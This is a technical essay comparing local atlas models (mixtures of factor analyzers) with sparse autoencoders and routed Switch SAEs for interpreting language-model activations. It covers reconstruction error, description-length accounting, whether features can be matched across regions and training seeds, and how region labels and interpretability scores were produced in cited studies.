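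At layer 18 the two methods reconstruct activations about equally well. The 8K MFA is 2% worse than the SAE with two thirds of the parameters, and the 32K MFA is 3% better with 2.7 times as many. At layer 6 the SAE is much better than even the largest MFA. The comparison does not match the number of active coefficients. The MFA uses fewer, since it has ten coordinates and a centroid, while public SAEs like these usually have several dozen active features.

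In the k-means columns, error is 1.3 to 1.5 times the MFA's at an equal number of regions, but the MFA stores eleven times as many vectors, so we would expect it to do somewhat better. A stricter comparison is between the MFA with 1,000 regions, which stores 11,000 vectors, and k-means with 32,000. The MFA still has slightly lower error in three rows and ties in the fourth. So at this scale, local axes are a better use of stored vectors than more centroids, much as they were on the circle.

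Nobody appears to have published loss recovered for an MFA on a language model. The reconstruction test by Shafran and colleagues measures only squared error. The gap matters because an MFA discards everything outside ten local directions, and the MLP result at GPT-2 layer 2 shows how much a small residual can matter. Loss recovered would be simple to measure, ideally alongside an SAE of similar size. The table shows how closely an MFA fits activations, but not how much of the model's behaviour the reconstruction preserves.

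### Counting supports and regions

SAEs usually reconstruct better because they have far more local models. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out in *SplInterp* that a TopK SAE, despite its single global dictionary, is also a collection of local linear models. The set of features active on an activation is called its *support*. For all activations with the same support, the encoder and decoder together are one linear map plus an offset. Each support therefore has its own region and its own flat surface, and an SAE with n features and k active has up to "n choose k" of them.

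Local PCA gives the best fit for fixed regions and ranks, so an SAE can't beat it on the same partition. Budd and colleagues illustrated this with 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. K-means had the highest error, a TopK SAE came next, and k-means with one local axis per cluster had the lowest.

Their analysis also gives a rule for choosing ranks. If each active coefficient adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss, a region should keep exactly the axes along which its variance exceeds λ.

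Each of an SAE's charts is worse than a local PCA chart, but the SAE has far more of them because its charts share vectors. A TopK SAE with 24,576 features stores 49,152 vectors, counting the encoder. Choosing 32 of the features gives about 10¹⁰⁵ possible supports. The same number of vectors would be enough for only 4,468 MFA regions of rank 10. Each SAE chart also has up to 32 dimensions, compared with ten for an MFA region.

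Taking logarithms turns these counts into bits. Naming one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits, so a support costs

log₂ C(24,576, 32) ≈ 349 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A width-matched Switch SAE with 16 experts names an expert first, then a support inside it, which costs 4 + log₂ C(1,536, 32) ≈ 225 bits. An MFA with 32,000 regions needs only 15.

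The coefficients also take bits to store. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, allow 7 bits for each positive coefficient. Coordinates that can also be negative need an eighth bit for the sign. The third row of the table below shows a dictionary of the kind that Fel and colleagues favour, in which the directions in each block switch on and off together.

| Model | Supports or regions | Bits to name one | Bits for coefficients | Total |
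|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, 32 of 24,576 features | about 10¹⁰⁵ | 349 | 224 | 573 |
| Switch SAE, 16 experts of 1,536 features, 32 active | about 10⁶⁸ | 225 | 224 | 449 |
| Block dictionary, 8 of 6,144 blocks of four | about 10²⁶ | 85 | 256 | 341 |
| MFA, 32,000 regions of rank 10 | 32,000 | 15 | 80 | 95 |

(The figures for naming a support are ceilings. Some features are much more common than others and many occur together, so a good code would use shorter names for the usual combinations.)

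This also makes the FLOP-matched Switch result easier to understand. With eight experts of 24,576 features each, identifying the expert adds only three bits to the TopK SAE's 349. A TopK SAE with all 196,608 features would need 445 bits. The Switch SAE has a dictionary eight times as large for almost the same message length, but it must take all 32 features from one expert.

### Comparing bits at the same error

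The MFA's 95 bits look like a bargain, but they buy a worse reconstruction. A fair comparison has to charge each model for what it leaves out. Fel and colleagues do this with a message in four parts:

total bits = support + coefficients + residual + share of the dictionary

The residual part is the number of bits needed to correct the reconstruction until its error falls to a chosen tolerance δ. A direction with leftover variance λ needs ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits, or none if λ is already below δ, so a direction with leftover variance 4δ needs one bit. Before this correction, the MFA in the table uses 478 fewer bits than the TopK SAE. If it leaves 500 more directions at 4δ than the SAE does, correcting them takes 500 bits, which is more than it saved. This could easily happen in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

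The answer depends on the error tolerance δ, which Fel and colleagues choose based on how much error is acceptable for a task. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and fed them to simple classifiers. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the variance explained fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. With the tolerance set at 20% of the variance, blocks of two to four directions gave a shorter total message than single directions. For a language model, one could set the tolerance by the rise in next-token loss.

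The last part of the message, the dictionary, is negligible for a TopK SAE on GPT-2. Its 38 million parameters, at 16 bits each, come to less than one bit per activation when spread over 820 million training tokens. The largest Llama MFA has 1.44 billion parameters and trained on 100 million activations. At the same precision, that is about 230 bits per activation, more than twice what the region and coordinates take together. This is too large to ignore, though it would shrink if the same MFA described more text.

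In an MFA, every region in principle has some responsibility for every activation, so encoding all the responsibilities would take a very long message. Fel and colleagues found that keeping only the most probable region for each activation greatly shortened the message and hardly changed the variance explained.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of many widths on handwritten digits and compared the message lengths of those with the same test error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits. Very wide ones with few active entries learned nearly whole digits, much as k-means would. The shortest messages came from SAEs in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

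They apply the same reasoning to an SAE for GPT-2 with about 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. It needs at most 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each. At the other extreme, they imagine a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which amounts to an atlas of points. They put its cost at 13,993 bits, but this seems to multiply two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006. That is still more than the SAE's 1,405, so their point stands, by a smaller margin. (The SAE also has the advantage of being allowed some error, since it explains only 93% of the variance.)

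### When attributes combine freely

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example with two yes/no attributes, A and B. Say each is present 10% of the time, independently of the other. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. Another has three features, for A alone, for B alone, and for both together. The second dictionary always has the lower L0, here 0.19 against 0.20. But if the code treats each feature separately, the first dictionary needs 0.938 bits per activation and the second needs 0.954. Now suppose each attribute is still present 10% of the time, but both are present together 9% of the time. The second dictionary then needs only 0.598 bits, while the first still needs 0.938.

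A mixture resembles the second dictionary, but it sends a single label for the whole combination, so it doesn't use bits on each feature separately. When A and B are independent, the label takes 0.938 bits, the same as the two shared features. However, the mixture has to store a separate region for every combination. With independent yes/no attributes, 32,000 regions are enough for 14 attributes but slightly too few for 15.

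Local axes ease this limit because an axis can represent an attribute that varies within a region, which avoids doubling the number of regions. But each region then needs its own copy of that axis, and each region has only ten axes.

Fel and colleagues saw MFAs fail on synthetic data that are a severe test of this kind. Each point is a sum of four shapes out of 128, which allows 10.7 million combinations, while the training set has 300,000 points. The MFA's overall explained variance levelled off at about 0.47. They also measured how well one unit of each model recovered one of the original shapes. The MFA scored 0.38, a TopK SAE 0.53, and their block dictionaries between 0.93 and 0.97.

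Keeping the MFA's subspaces but letting each point use several at once, with the coefficients fitted jointly, raised the score to about 0.88. The MFA had therefore found useful subspaces, but its rule of one region per point had limited its score.

Attributes that exist only in one region have the opposite effect. The axis that separates "League" from "Commission" in the region for "National" is of little use elsewhere. In an MFA, specifying the region also specifies its ten axes, which takes about 15 bits in total. If the MFA's 352,000 centroids and loadings were an ordinary dictionary in which any 11 could be active, specifying the active set would take about 177 bits.

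The SAE reconstructs activations much better than the MFA at Gemma layer 6, which suggests that much of the variation there combines freely across contexts. At layer 18 the two perform almost equally well, which suggests that less of the variation combines freely there. These inferences are tentative because the SAE and the MFA also differ in their number of active coefficients and in how they were trained.

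### Activations unlike the training data

The average error on familiar text does not show how badly an MFA reconstructs activations that no region fits. The Wikipedia test by Shafran and colleagues provides little evidence about this, because the training data, The Pile, includes Wikipedia.

The counting argument implies that a mixture will first struggle with new combinations of familiar attributes. Suppose the training activations lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each coordinate records one attribute, and a new activation has both attributes, at (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction for each attribute reconstructs it exactly. A mixture with a region at each of the three training points can't learn any local directions, because the activations within each region don't vary. It therefore assigns the new activation to (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a squared error of 1. The dictionary's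 advantage is smaller for attributes absent from the training data, because it would fail on those too.

Routed SAEs may have a milder form of the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues switched from web text to the biomedical questions, their Switch SAE fell further behind, particularly at an L0 of 32 or more, while the Scale SAE kept its lead. This may be because the router sends an unfamiliar activation to an expert that lacks a feature needed to reconstruct it, even though another expert has that feature. Activating several experts makes this less likely.

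Anyone who publishes an atlas could test how well it reconstructs unfamiliar text, with little extra work, by separately reporting error and loss recovered on a kind of text that the training set lacks, such as a rare programming language. For an MFA, plotting error against p(x) would also show how low p(x) can fall before analysts should ignore the region labels.

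## Testing whether features can be compared across regions

Feature 7 of a global dictionary is one vector, whatever text the model is reading. In an atlas, every region has its own seventh axis, and the number is only a position in a list, so axis 7 of region 412 may have nothing to do with axis 7 of region 413. The same goes for feature 7 in two experts of a Switch SAE. Several common kinds of analysis rely on a feature keeping its identity:

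- *Counts.* If eight experts each have a feature for French, a researcher who counts how often one of them fires will miss most of the French text.
- *Probes.* A linear probe predicts a property, such as past tense, from a weighted sum of coordinates. Weights learned in region 412 mean nothing when applied to the coordinates of region 413.
- *Circuits.* A circuit is a set of links from features at one layer to features at a later one. If two linked concepts have eight copies each, one link turns into as many as 64.
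- *Steering vectors.* A direction that strengthens a concept when added in one region may do nothing in another, or may weaken it, as with clockwise steps on opposite sides of the circle.

Axes from different regions can still be compared in principle, because every local axis is also a vector in the full activation space. One can measure how many of them match, and how closely.

### Near-copies among experts

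The quickest test is to find the most similar decoder direction in the dictionary for each feature. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Mudide and colleagues counted a feature as a likely duplicate if its cosine with its nearest neighbour was above 0.9 (an angle of less than 26 degrees). They found none in TopK SAEs, but 5 to 10% of features in Switch SAEs of the same width were likely duplicates. This share was lower when more features were active at once.

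"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" estimates that duplicate features waste up to 10% of a Switch SAE's capacity. The loss is that high only if the duplicates come in large groups. If they come in pairs, removing one of each pair frees at most 5% of the capacity. Some groups are larger than pairs, since a two-dimensional map of the encoder directions showed tight clusters of features from several experts.

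Experts can also overlap without containing near-copies of each other's features. For every pair of experts in a 16-expert Switch SAE, Mudide and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each feature in one expert and its nearest neighbour in the other. Every pair scored higher than random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE, which score about 0.2. (Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.12.) If the router had divided the features cleanly, the experts would have scored the same as the random blocks. Expert 0 overlapped little with most of the others, while experts 7 and 10 were very similar.

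Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the Scale SAE, which runs several experts at once, cuts redundancy by 99% compared with earlier routed SAEs. They also measure redundancy as the share of features with a neighbour whose similarity is above 0.9. If 10% of the features in a Switch SAE with 24,576 features were redundant, a 99% cut would leave only about 25. Their detailed results support a reduction more strongly than they support the 99% figure. Models with two or more active experts had clearly fewer redundant features than models with one, but the only reduction quantified there comes from feature scaling, which cut the share by more than half at an L0 of 16.

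In a related experiment, Xu and colleagues compared the sets of features active on 13,500 verbs from web text. The single-expert models had some of the least similar sets, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundancy rather than to precise, specialised features. If the router sends two past-tense verbs to different experts, each verb activates its own expert's copy of the past-tense feature, and the two sets appear to have nothing in common. The same counting problem can therefore make a dictionary full of duplicates look diverse.

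Two features with a high decoder cosine write in nearly the same direction, but they may still fire under different conditions. A Switch SAE runs only one expert on each activation, so features from different experts never fire together in normal use. The direct way to test whether they respond to the same activations is to bypass the router, run both experts' encoders on the same activations, and correlate the two features' scores.

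### Comparing whole subspaces

Matching axes one at a time is too strict a test for an MFA, because any rotation of a region's loadings fits equally well. Two regions may therefore span the same subspace without sharing any axes. Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem.

Let the columns of Wᵤ and Wᵥ be the axes of charts u and v, perpendicular and scaled to length 1 as in local PCA. The *overlap matrix*

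S = WᵥᵀWᵤ

contains the cosine between every axis of v and every axis of u. Its singular values are the cosines between the best-matched directions in the two subspaces, and they don't depend on which axes describe each subspace.

Take a space with three perpendicular directions, e₁, e₂ and e₃. Chart u has the axes e₁ and e₂. Chart v has the axes e₂ and 0.5e₁ + 0.87e₃. The overlap matrix is then:

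| | Axis 1 of u | Axis 2 of u |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 of v | 0 | 1 |
| Axis 2 of v | 0.5 | 0 |

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the charts share one direction, e₂, which has moved from second place to first. The best match for e₁ is 60 degrees away. Comparing the axes by number misses the shared direction because it gives a cosine of 0 for both pairs.

Now suppose an activation has coordinates (3, 2) in chart u, and ignore the centroids for a moment. Multiplying by S gives (2, 1.5) in chart v. The 2 has changed places but is otherwise intact. The 3 has shrunk to 1.5, and chart v reconstructs only a quarter of that component's squared length. With the centroids included, the full conversion is

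zᵥ = Wᵥᵀ(μᵤ + Wᵤzᵤ − μᵥ)

If we rotate the axes of v by 45 degrees within their plane, the subspace and the singular values stay the same, but the largest cosine between an axis of u and an axis of v drops to 0.71. A search for near-copies with a cosine above 0.9 would find none, even though the charts still share a direction exactly.

Random subspaces overlap little in high dimensions. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space typically have singular values of around 0.05, so a value of 0.5 would be far above chance. But two charts could reach that value without sharing a concept, because a few directions often have high variance across all of a model's activations, and neighbouring charts may overlap only in those directions.

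### Matching neighbouring charts in Llama 3.2 3B

Javidnia ran tests of this kind on about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, taken from Wikipedia articles, web pages and code. K-means divided the activations into 128 clusters, and PCA gave each cluster 32 axes. Linking every cluster to its nearest neighbours produced 580 pairs. To match the two clusters in a pair, Javidnia used the activations near their boundary, defined as those whose two nearest centroids were the pair's. Only 192 pairs had enough of these activations, and the largest connected group contained 90 of the 128 clusters.

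For each pair, Javidnia computed two maps from the coordinates of u to those of v:

1. The *axis map* P is the rotation closest to the overlap matrix. (Rotations here include reflections.) In the worked example, P simply swaps the two axes.
2. The *data map* Q comes from the boundary activations. A regression predicts their coordinates in v from their coordinates in u, and Q is the rotation closest to the fitted map.

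The *shear* of a pair measures the disagreement between the two maps:

shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

Here k = 32 is the number of axes, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The shear is 0 if the maps are identical, 1 if they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. The mean shear over 173 pairs was 0.20. At that shear, the two maps send an axis to directions with an average cosine of 0.92, so the maps agree rather well.

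The shear doesn't measure how much two charts have in common. If the boundary activations varied equally in every direction, P and Q would be identical and the shear would be 0, even for charts that shared almost nothing. Taking the closest rotation also discards the singular values, so a direction that half persists counts the same as one that persists fully. When Javidnia required the fitted map to keep at least 2% of every direction's length, the largest connected group fell from 173 pairs to 75, which suggests that many neighbouring charts have at least one direction with practically no counterpart in the other chart.

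Javidnia's second score tests whether the matching depends on the route. If charts fit together consistently, carrying a direction from A to B to C and back to A should return it to where it started. For each step, Javidnia takes g = PᵀQ, which is the identity matrix I when the two maps agree, and multiplies these matrices around the loop to get h. Then

loop mismatch = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

The mean mismatch over 84 loops was 0.554, which means that a direction and its image after the loop have an average cosine of about 0.69. The maximum mismatch is √2, for a loop that reverses every direction, although Javidnia gives the range as 0 to 1. A random rotation scores about 1.

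This apparent inconsistency may be only the shear accumulated around the loop. If the disagreements at successive steps are unrelated, their average cosines multiply, so a loop of four steps, each with a shear of 0.20, would score 0.53, and a loop of five would score 0.58. The definition is also flawed because each g is written in the axes of the chart where the step begins, but the product treats all the charts as if they used the same axes. Flipping the arbitrary sign of one PCA axis can therefore change the loop's score. Multiplying the data maps Q themselves around the loop would avoid this.

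Javidnia repeated the analysis with random axes in place of the PCA axes, and on other layers and models:

| Setting | Median shear | Mean loop mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 16 | 0.206 | 0.554 |
| The same, with random axes | 0.644 | 1.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 4 | 0.262 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 0.162 | 0.430 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 0.239 | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 0.173 | 0.546 |

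With random axes, the loops score about the same as random rotations, so the real charts fit together much better than arbitrary ones. The highest score was 1.045, which should be impossible because the scale's maximum is 1. The test is easy to pass, since 32 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space capture only about 1% of an activation's squared length on average. The result also counts as much for a global dictionary as against one, because it shows that neighbouring charts share a good deal of structure.

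A stricter control would split one cluster into random halves, fit axes to each half, and compute the same scores. Any shear between the halves would come from sampling. Sampling seems to matter, since the shear for one pair of charts fell from 0.074 with 256 boundary activations to 0.040 with 2,736. Pairs with few boundary activations probably look less compatible than they are.

The largest shear in Javidnia's main results is 0.374, but the shear between charts 3 and 33 is near 0.70, which is what unrelated maps would give. Javidnia uses this pair to show that the estimates are stable, and its shear stays near 0.70 whether the calculation uses 256 activations or 4,000, so more data won't fix the discrepancy. Javidnia saved maps for 192 pairs but analysed 183, so this pair could be one of the nine left out, or the stability test could have combined axes from different runs. Javidnia doesn't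 explain the discrepancy, so 0.374 is not a safe upper limit for the whole atlas.

The averages stay similar when the settings change. Five random seeds gave mean loop mismatches between 0.545 and 0.558, but every run used the same activations and clusters, so we don't know how much a new clustering would change the result. Increasing the number of clusters from 64 to 256 lowered the median shear from 0.218 to 0.193. However, using more clusters may not make distant regions easier to compare, because the route between them has more steps.

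Javidnia acknowledges that all these mismatches are relative to P, the chosen stand-in for a true correspondence. Neither P nor Q uses any information about meaning. A more direct test would start from a concept with labelled examples in both regions, such as past and present tense. One would compute the difference between the two class means in each region, use P or Q to map the first region's difference into the second region, and check whether the two differences align.

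### Giving the charts common coordinates

Part of the mismatch comes from training, because keeping axes consistent between regions does not raise an MFA's likelihood. *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models* (Roweis, Saul and Hinton, 2001) added a term to the training objective that favours consistency. Each region gets a map from its own coordinates to global coordinates that all regions share. When two regions are both partly responsible for a data point, each region's map gives the point a global position, and the added term penalises differences between these positions. Training then rotates the local axes until the positions from neighbouring regions match, and the rotations themselves do not lower the likelihood.

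*Automatic Alignment of Local Representations* (Teh and Roweis, 2002) aligns the charts after training, so its method could be applied to an existing atlas. A point's global position is the average of the positions its regions predict, weighted by responsibility. The only unknowns are the regions' maps, and the cost function has a single best solution. An atlas with 1,000 regions of rank 10 has 11,000 unknowns for each global coordinate, however many activations it describes. An atlas with 32,000 such regions has 352,000, which is a large problem but may still be tractable. Matthew Brand's *Charting a Manifold* (2002) instead encourages neighbouring charts to span similar subspaces during fitting, then joins them with one map per chart.

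All three methods need overlapping charts, and language-model activations may not provide enough overlap. Two thirds of the neighbouring pairs in Javidnia's atlas had too few boundary activations to match. An MFA usually assigns almost all the responsibility for an activation to one region, so it would probably leave even fewer shared points. Some axes, such as those in the "National" region, have no counterpart in other regions, but a method that puts every region into the same few coordinates will match them anyway. It seems safer to align only the directions with high singular values and leave the rest local.

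A simpler remedy for routed SAEs is to put common features in dedicated experts that run on every token. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the DeepSeekMoE design for language models has such *shared experts* alongside the experts that the router selects. The shared experts learn what is useful for all tokens, so the others don't each have to learn it again. Mudide and colleagues list this design as one that future routed SAEs could try.

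A shared expert could save many dictionary slots. Suppose 400 features occur in every kind of text and a Switch SAE has 16 experts. Storing a copy of each feature in every expert takes 6,400 slots. Storing the features once in a shared expert frees 6,000 of them, about a quarter of a dictionary with 24,576 features. Counts and steering vectors for the shared features would also carry over across regions. This design doesn't prevent the other experts from learning copies, so one would still have to run the near-copy test.

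### Global dictionaries change between training runs

A defender of local models can reply that global dictionaries aren't a fixed standard either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

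By this measure, two 32,768-feature SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two 131,072-feature SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched features had good explanations, so any one SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

(The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much more lenient than the 0.9 that Mudide and colleagues used for duplicates. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable.)

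Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They matched only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries, both of which should raise this figure. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

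One proposed explanation is that unstable features often lie in a shared subspace that each run divides up differently. A test of this idea used synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Training recovered the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This instability resembles the rotation problem in a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA).

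The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable features there have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and subspaces that large overlap a good deal by chance.

Both groups also found older ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, under 1% of features were unstable in ReLU SAEs, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK SAEs, although the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations better. In their main setting, more training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

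A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference on loss recovered, but only 2% of the features passed a strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed.

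This could be a particular problem for routed SAEs, because each expert trains on only part of the data. With 820 million training tokens and an even split, each of 16 experts gets about 51 million activations, and each of 128 experts gets about 6 million. Each expert also has fewer features to learn, which may make up for the smaller share of data. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test routed SAEs, and doing so would require training the same Switch SAE from several seeds.

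Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specific ones. For example, one punctuation feature might become separate features for commas, brackets and full stops. A researcher comparing a small dictionary with a large one must then work out which features correspond, as they would with the axes of two charts.

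Seed dependence and feature splitting weaken the claim that a global dictionary lists a model's true features, but they cause trouble mainly when a researcher compares two dictionaries. Within one trained dictionary, feature 7 is the same vector in every sentence, so a researcher can count it or steer with it throughout. An atlas is at a disadvantage here because its features have to be matched across regions even within a single trained atlas, and its regions and axes may also change with the seed.

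Pooling features from several training runs can reduce seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from independently trained SAEs, merged those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. One could similarly merge near-copies across the experts of a Switch SAE into a shared expert and then train a little longer.

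The equivalent experiment for an atlas would be to fit it several times from scratch, match regions across runs by their centroids and members, and compute the singular values between the matched subspaces. If the subspaces reappear more reliably than single SAE features do, researchers could compare each region's subspace as a whole across runs and leave its individual axes unlabelled.

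## Interpreting why an activation was sent to a region

A local model describes an activation by the region it belongs to and its coordinates inside that region. The meaning of the coordinates depends on the region. For example, Shafran and colleagues found a narrow region in Gemma-2-2B for the word "developing". Moving along three of its loadings promotes words about symptoms, countries and drug development, respectively. An analyst could then describe an activation in this region as "the word 'developing', as in developing countries".

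An activation's assignment to a region needs its own explanation because a label such as "developing" describes what the region's members have in common, not why the activation was assigned there instead of to a neighboring region.

For an MFA, the reason an activation went to one region rather than another can be calculated exactly. The log ratio of the two regions' responsibilities is a sum of three terms, which compare how well each region fits the activation, how widely each spreads its probability, and how common each is. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the point at 2 went to the broad region B because B's better fit outweighed the penalty for its greater width. This explains the assignment completely, but in terms of distances and variances, whereas a researcher usually wants to know which concept made the difference.

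### How MFA regions get their labels

To label a region, Shafran and colleagues sampled 25 contexts that have high likelihood under that region's Gaussian and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, summarise the pattern. The model also classed each region as *narrow* (one word or a fixed structure) or *broad* (a theme with some variety), and each end of each loading as semantic or syntactic. A semantic pattern survives a paraphrase of the text, while a syntactic one depends on form, such as capital letters or an opening quotation mark. (They report sampling 250 regions from every MFA and 600 in total, but 12 MFAs would give 3,000.)

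The contexts are chosen by their likelihood under the region, not by its responsibility for them, so they show its most typical members. Activations near a boundary may look different, especially in a broad region that surrounds a narrow one. The description prompt also requires a single, clear pattern even when the examples are uninformative, so every region gets a confident label, whether or not it has a theme. Running the same prompt on random sets of 25 contexts would show how convincing the resulting labels look.

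In the larger atlases, Gemma's regions are mostly narrow and Llama's are mostly broad, so an analyst learns more from the coordinates in Gemma and from the region labels in Llama. Loadings are more often syntactic in narrow regions than in broad ones, but in both models the share of semantic loadings rises with the number of regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the difference between Gemma and Llama may come partly from the models' normalisation and attention designs, but they didn't test this.

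A theme often extends beyond one region. Of the 670 regions examined, 61% had the same theme as at least one of their three nearest neighbours, 36% as at least two, and 20% as all three. On average, about 39% of neighbours matched. If each neighbour matched independently at that rate, 77% of regions would have at least one match and only 6% would have three. The real matches are more concentrated, so some regions belong to large neighbourhoods with a shared theme, and others have no matching neighbours. The language model that judged the matches could count themes that were related but not identical, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen regions, so we don't know how many matches it would find by chance.

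When several neighbouring regions cover one theme, such as emotions, there may be no interesting reason why an activation was sent to one of them rather than another. The boundary between two such regions may be an artifact of how the mixture was fitted.

Annotators agreed much more about regions than about loadings. Shafran and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On 29 regions, three human annotators had a kappa of 1.0, and GPT-5-mini agreed with all of them. On 58 loadings, the humans averaged a kappa of only 0.29 with one another, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.44 with the humans.

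The perfect score covers only the choice between broad and narrow, which was easy because the instructions gave a simple rule: if the token is always the same, the region is narrow. The kappa doesn't measure whether the annotators' written descriptions named the same theme. The loading task was harder because annotators had to decide whether a pattern lies in the meaning or the form. Low agreement on loadings would also be expected if many of them are arbitrary mixtures, since any rotation of them fits equally well. The language model met the researchers' criterion for replacing a human annotator on both tasks, but on loadings this only means that it matched people who often disagree with each other.

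### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues also compared whole descriptions. They wrote each reconstruction as a sum of vectors, judged which of the vectors were interpretable, and computed

interpretability fraction = total length of the interpretable vectors / total length of all the vectors

An MFA has two vectors per activation, the centroid and the local offset, while an SAE has one for each active feature. The average fraction was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs, each with a reported spread of 0.2.

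The test used only 50 activations per method. The gap is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it, but 50 activations are too few to compare models or layers. The MFA's individual scores seem to be almost all near 0 or 1, because their standard deviation of 0.2 is about the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.96. That standard deviation would arise if 48 activations scored 1 and two scored 0.

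Having only two terms also makes a high score easier to reach. Suppose the centroid has length 9 and the offset has length 3. If the centroid's label fits, the score is at least 0.75, even if the offset is hard to interpret. But part of the centroid's length comes from the mean of the whole layer, which is the same for every activation and so doesn't help explain this one. The SAE keeps a similar shared vector outside its features, and the formula leaves it out. If the centroid were only 4 units from the layer's mean, measuring it from that mean would lower the minimum score to 4/7, or 0.57.

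The formula also doesn't penalise vague labels. An atlas with one region, no axes and the label "text" would score 1 on every activation. The fraction is therefore meaningful only alongside the reconstruction error and some measure of how specific the labels are.

The judging procedures differed as well:

| Part of the description | Evidence shown to the judge | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | a description written from the region's high-likelihood contexts | not stated separately |
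| MFA offset | the activation's ten nearest neighbours and ten farthest points in the region | graduate students |
| SAE feature | an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features | a language model |

The MFA's offset gets an explanation made for the occasion, from the activations most similar to the one in question. The SAE's features must match descriptions that somebody generated earlier from each feature's strongest examples, and a feature that fires weakly may be responding to something those examples don't show. The language model also had to decide whether each feature was relevant to one specific token. A feature that tracks the style of the document could fail that test and still be meaningful. (On a sample of 100 judgments, the language model and graduate students had a kappa of 0.61, so the judge was reasonably reliable at the task it was given.)

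A fairer test would give both methods the same task. One could find the activations whose SAE feature strengths are most similar to the target's, add a contrasting set, and ask the same students whether the neighbours share a concept. Alternatively, one could judge the MFA's offset from labels written in advance for its loadings. This would probably lower the MFA's score a good deal, because people agree so little about loadings.

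I expect part of the gap would remain, because two terms are easier to read than several dozen. But the published figures don't establish that MFA descriptions are three times as interpretable.

### Routers trained to share the work

We have even less reason to expect meaningful assignments from a Switch SAE's router. Its load-balancing loss, which Mudide and colleagues added to reduce overhead, can split a large topic between experts and group small ones together, as the example with two unequal clusters showed. Expert 5 could then handle a fifth of all computer code, or chess, knitting and four other topics.

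The available evidence suggests that experts partially specialise. The duplication tests found more overlap between experts than a clean division of features would produce. Mudide and colleagues also plotted the features of a Switch SAE with eight experts in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together. The encoder vectors clustered by expert, while the decoder vectors were more diffuse.

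Training must have produced this difference, because each encoder vector starts out parallel to its decoder vector. One plausible reason is that an expert's encoder only has to distinguish the activations it receives, so its vectors adapt to that part of the space. The experts could still represent much the same concepts, so the map is evidence that routing shapes how experts detect features, but not that each expert has a theme.

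Automated interpretability tests don't settle this either, because they score features, not experts. Mudide and colleagues tested 1,000 random features by having one language model write an explanation of each feature from its strongest examples, and another use the explanation to predict whether the feature fires on new text. Switch SAEs that used the same computation as a TopK SAE had similar scores. For Switch SAEs with the same total width, the predictions were more accurate on text where the feature fires but less accurate on text where it doesn't.

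Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplicates of common features, which are easy to detect and prone to false alarms. Routing could explain the false alarms. If experts 3 and 5 each have a feature for French, the copy in expert 3 does not fire on French text that goes to expert 5. A judge who reads "fires on French" will wrongly predict that it does. The explanation describes the feature correctly but omits the condition that the router must first choose expert 3. An accurate explanation of a routed feature therefore has to include the routing condition.

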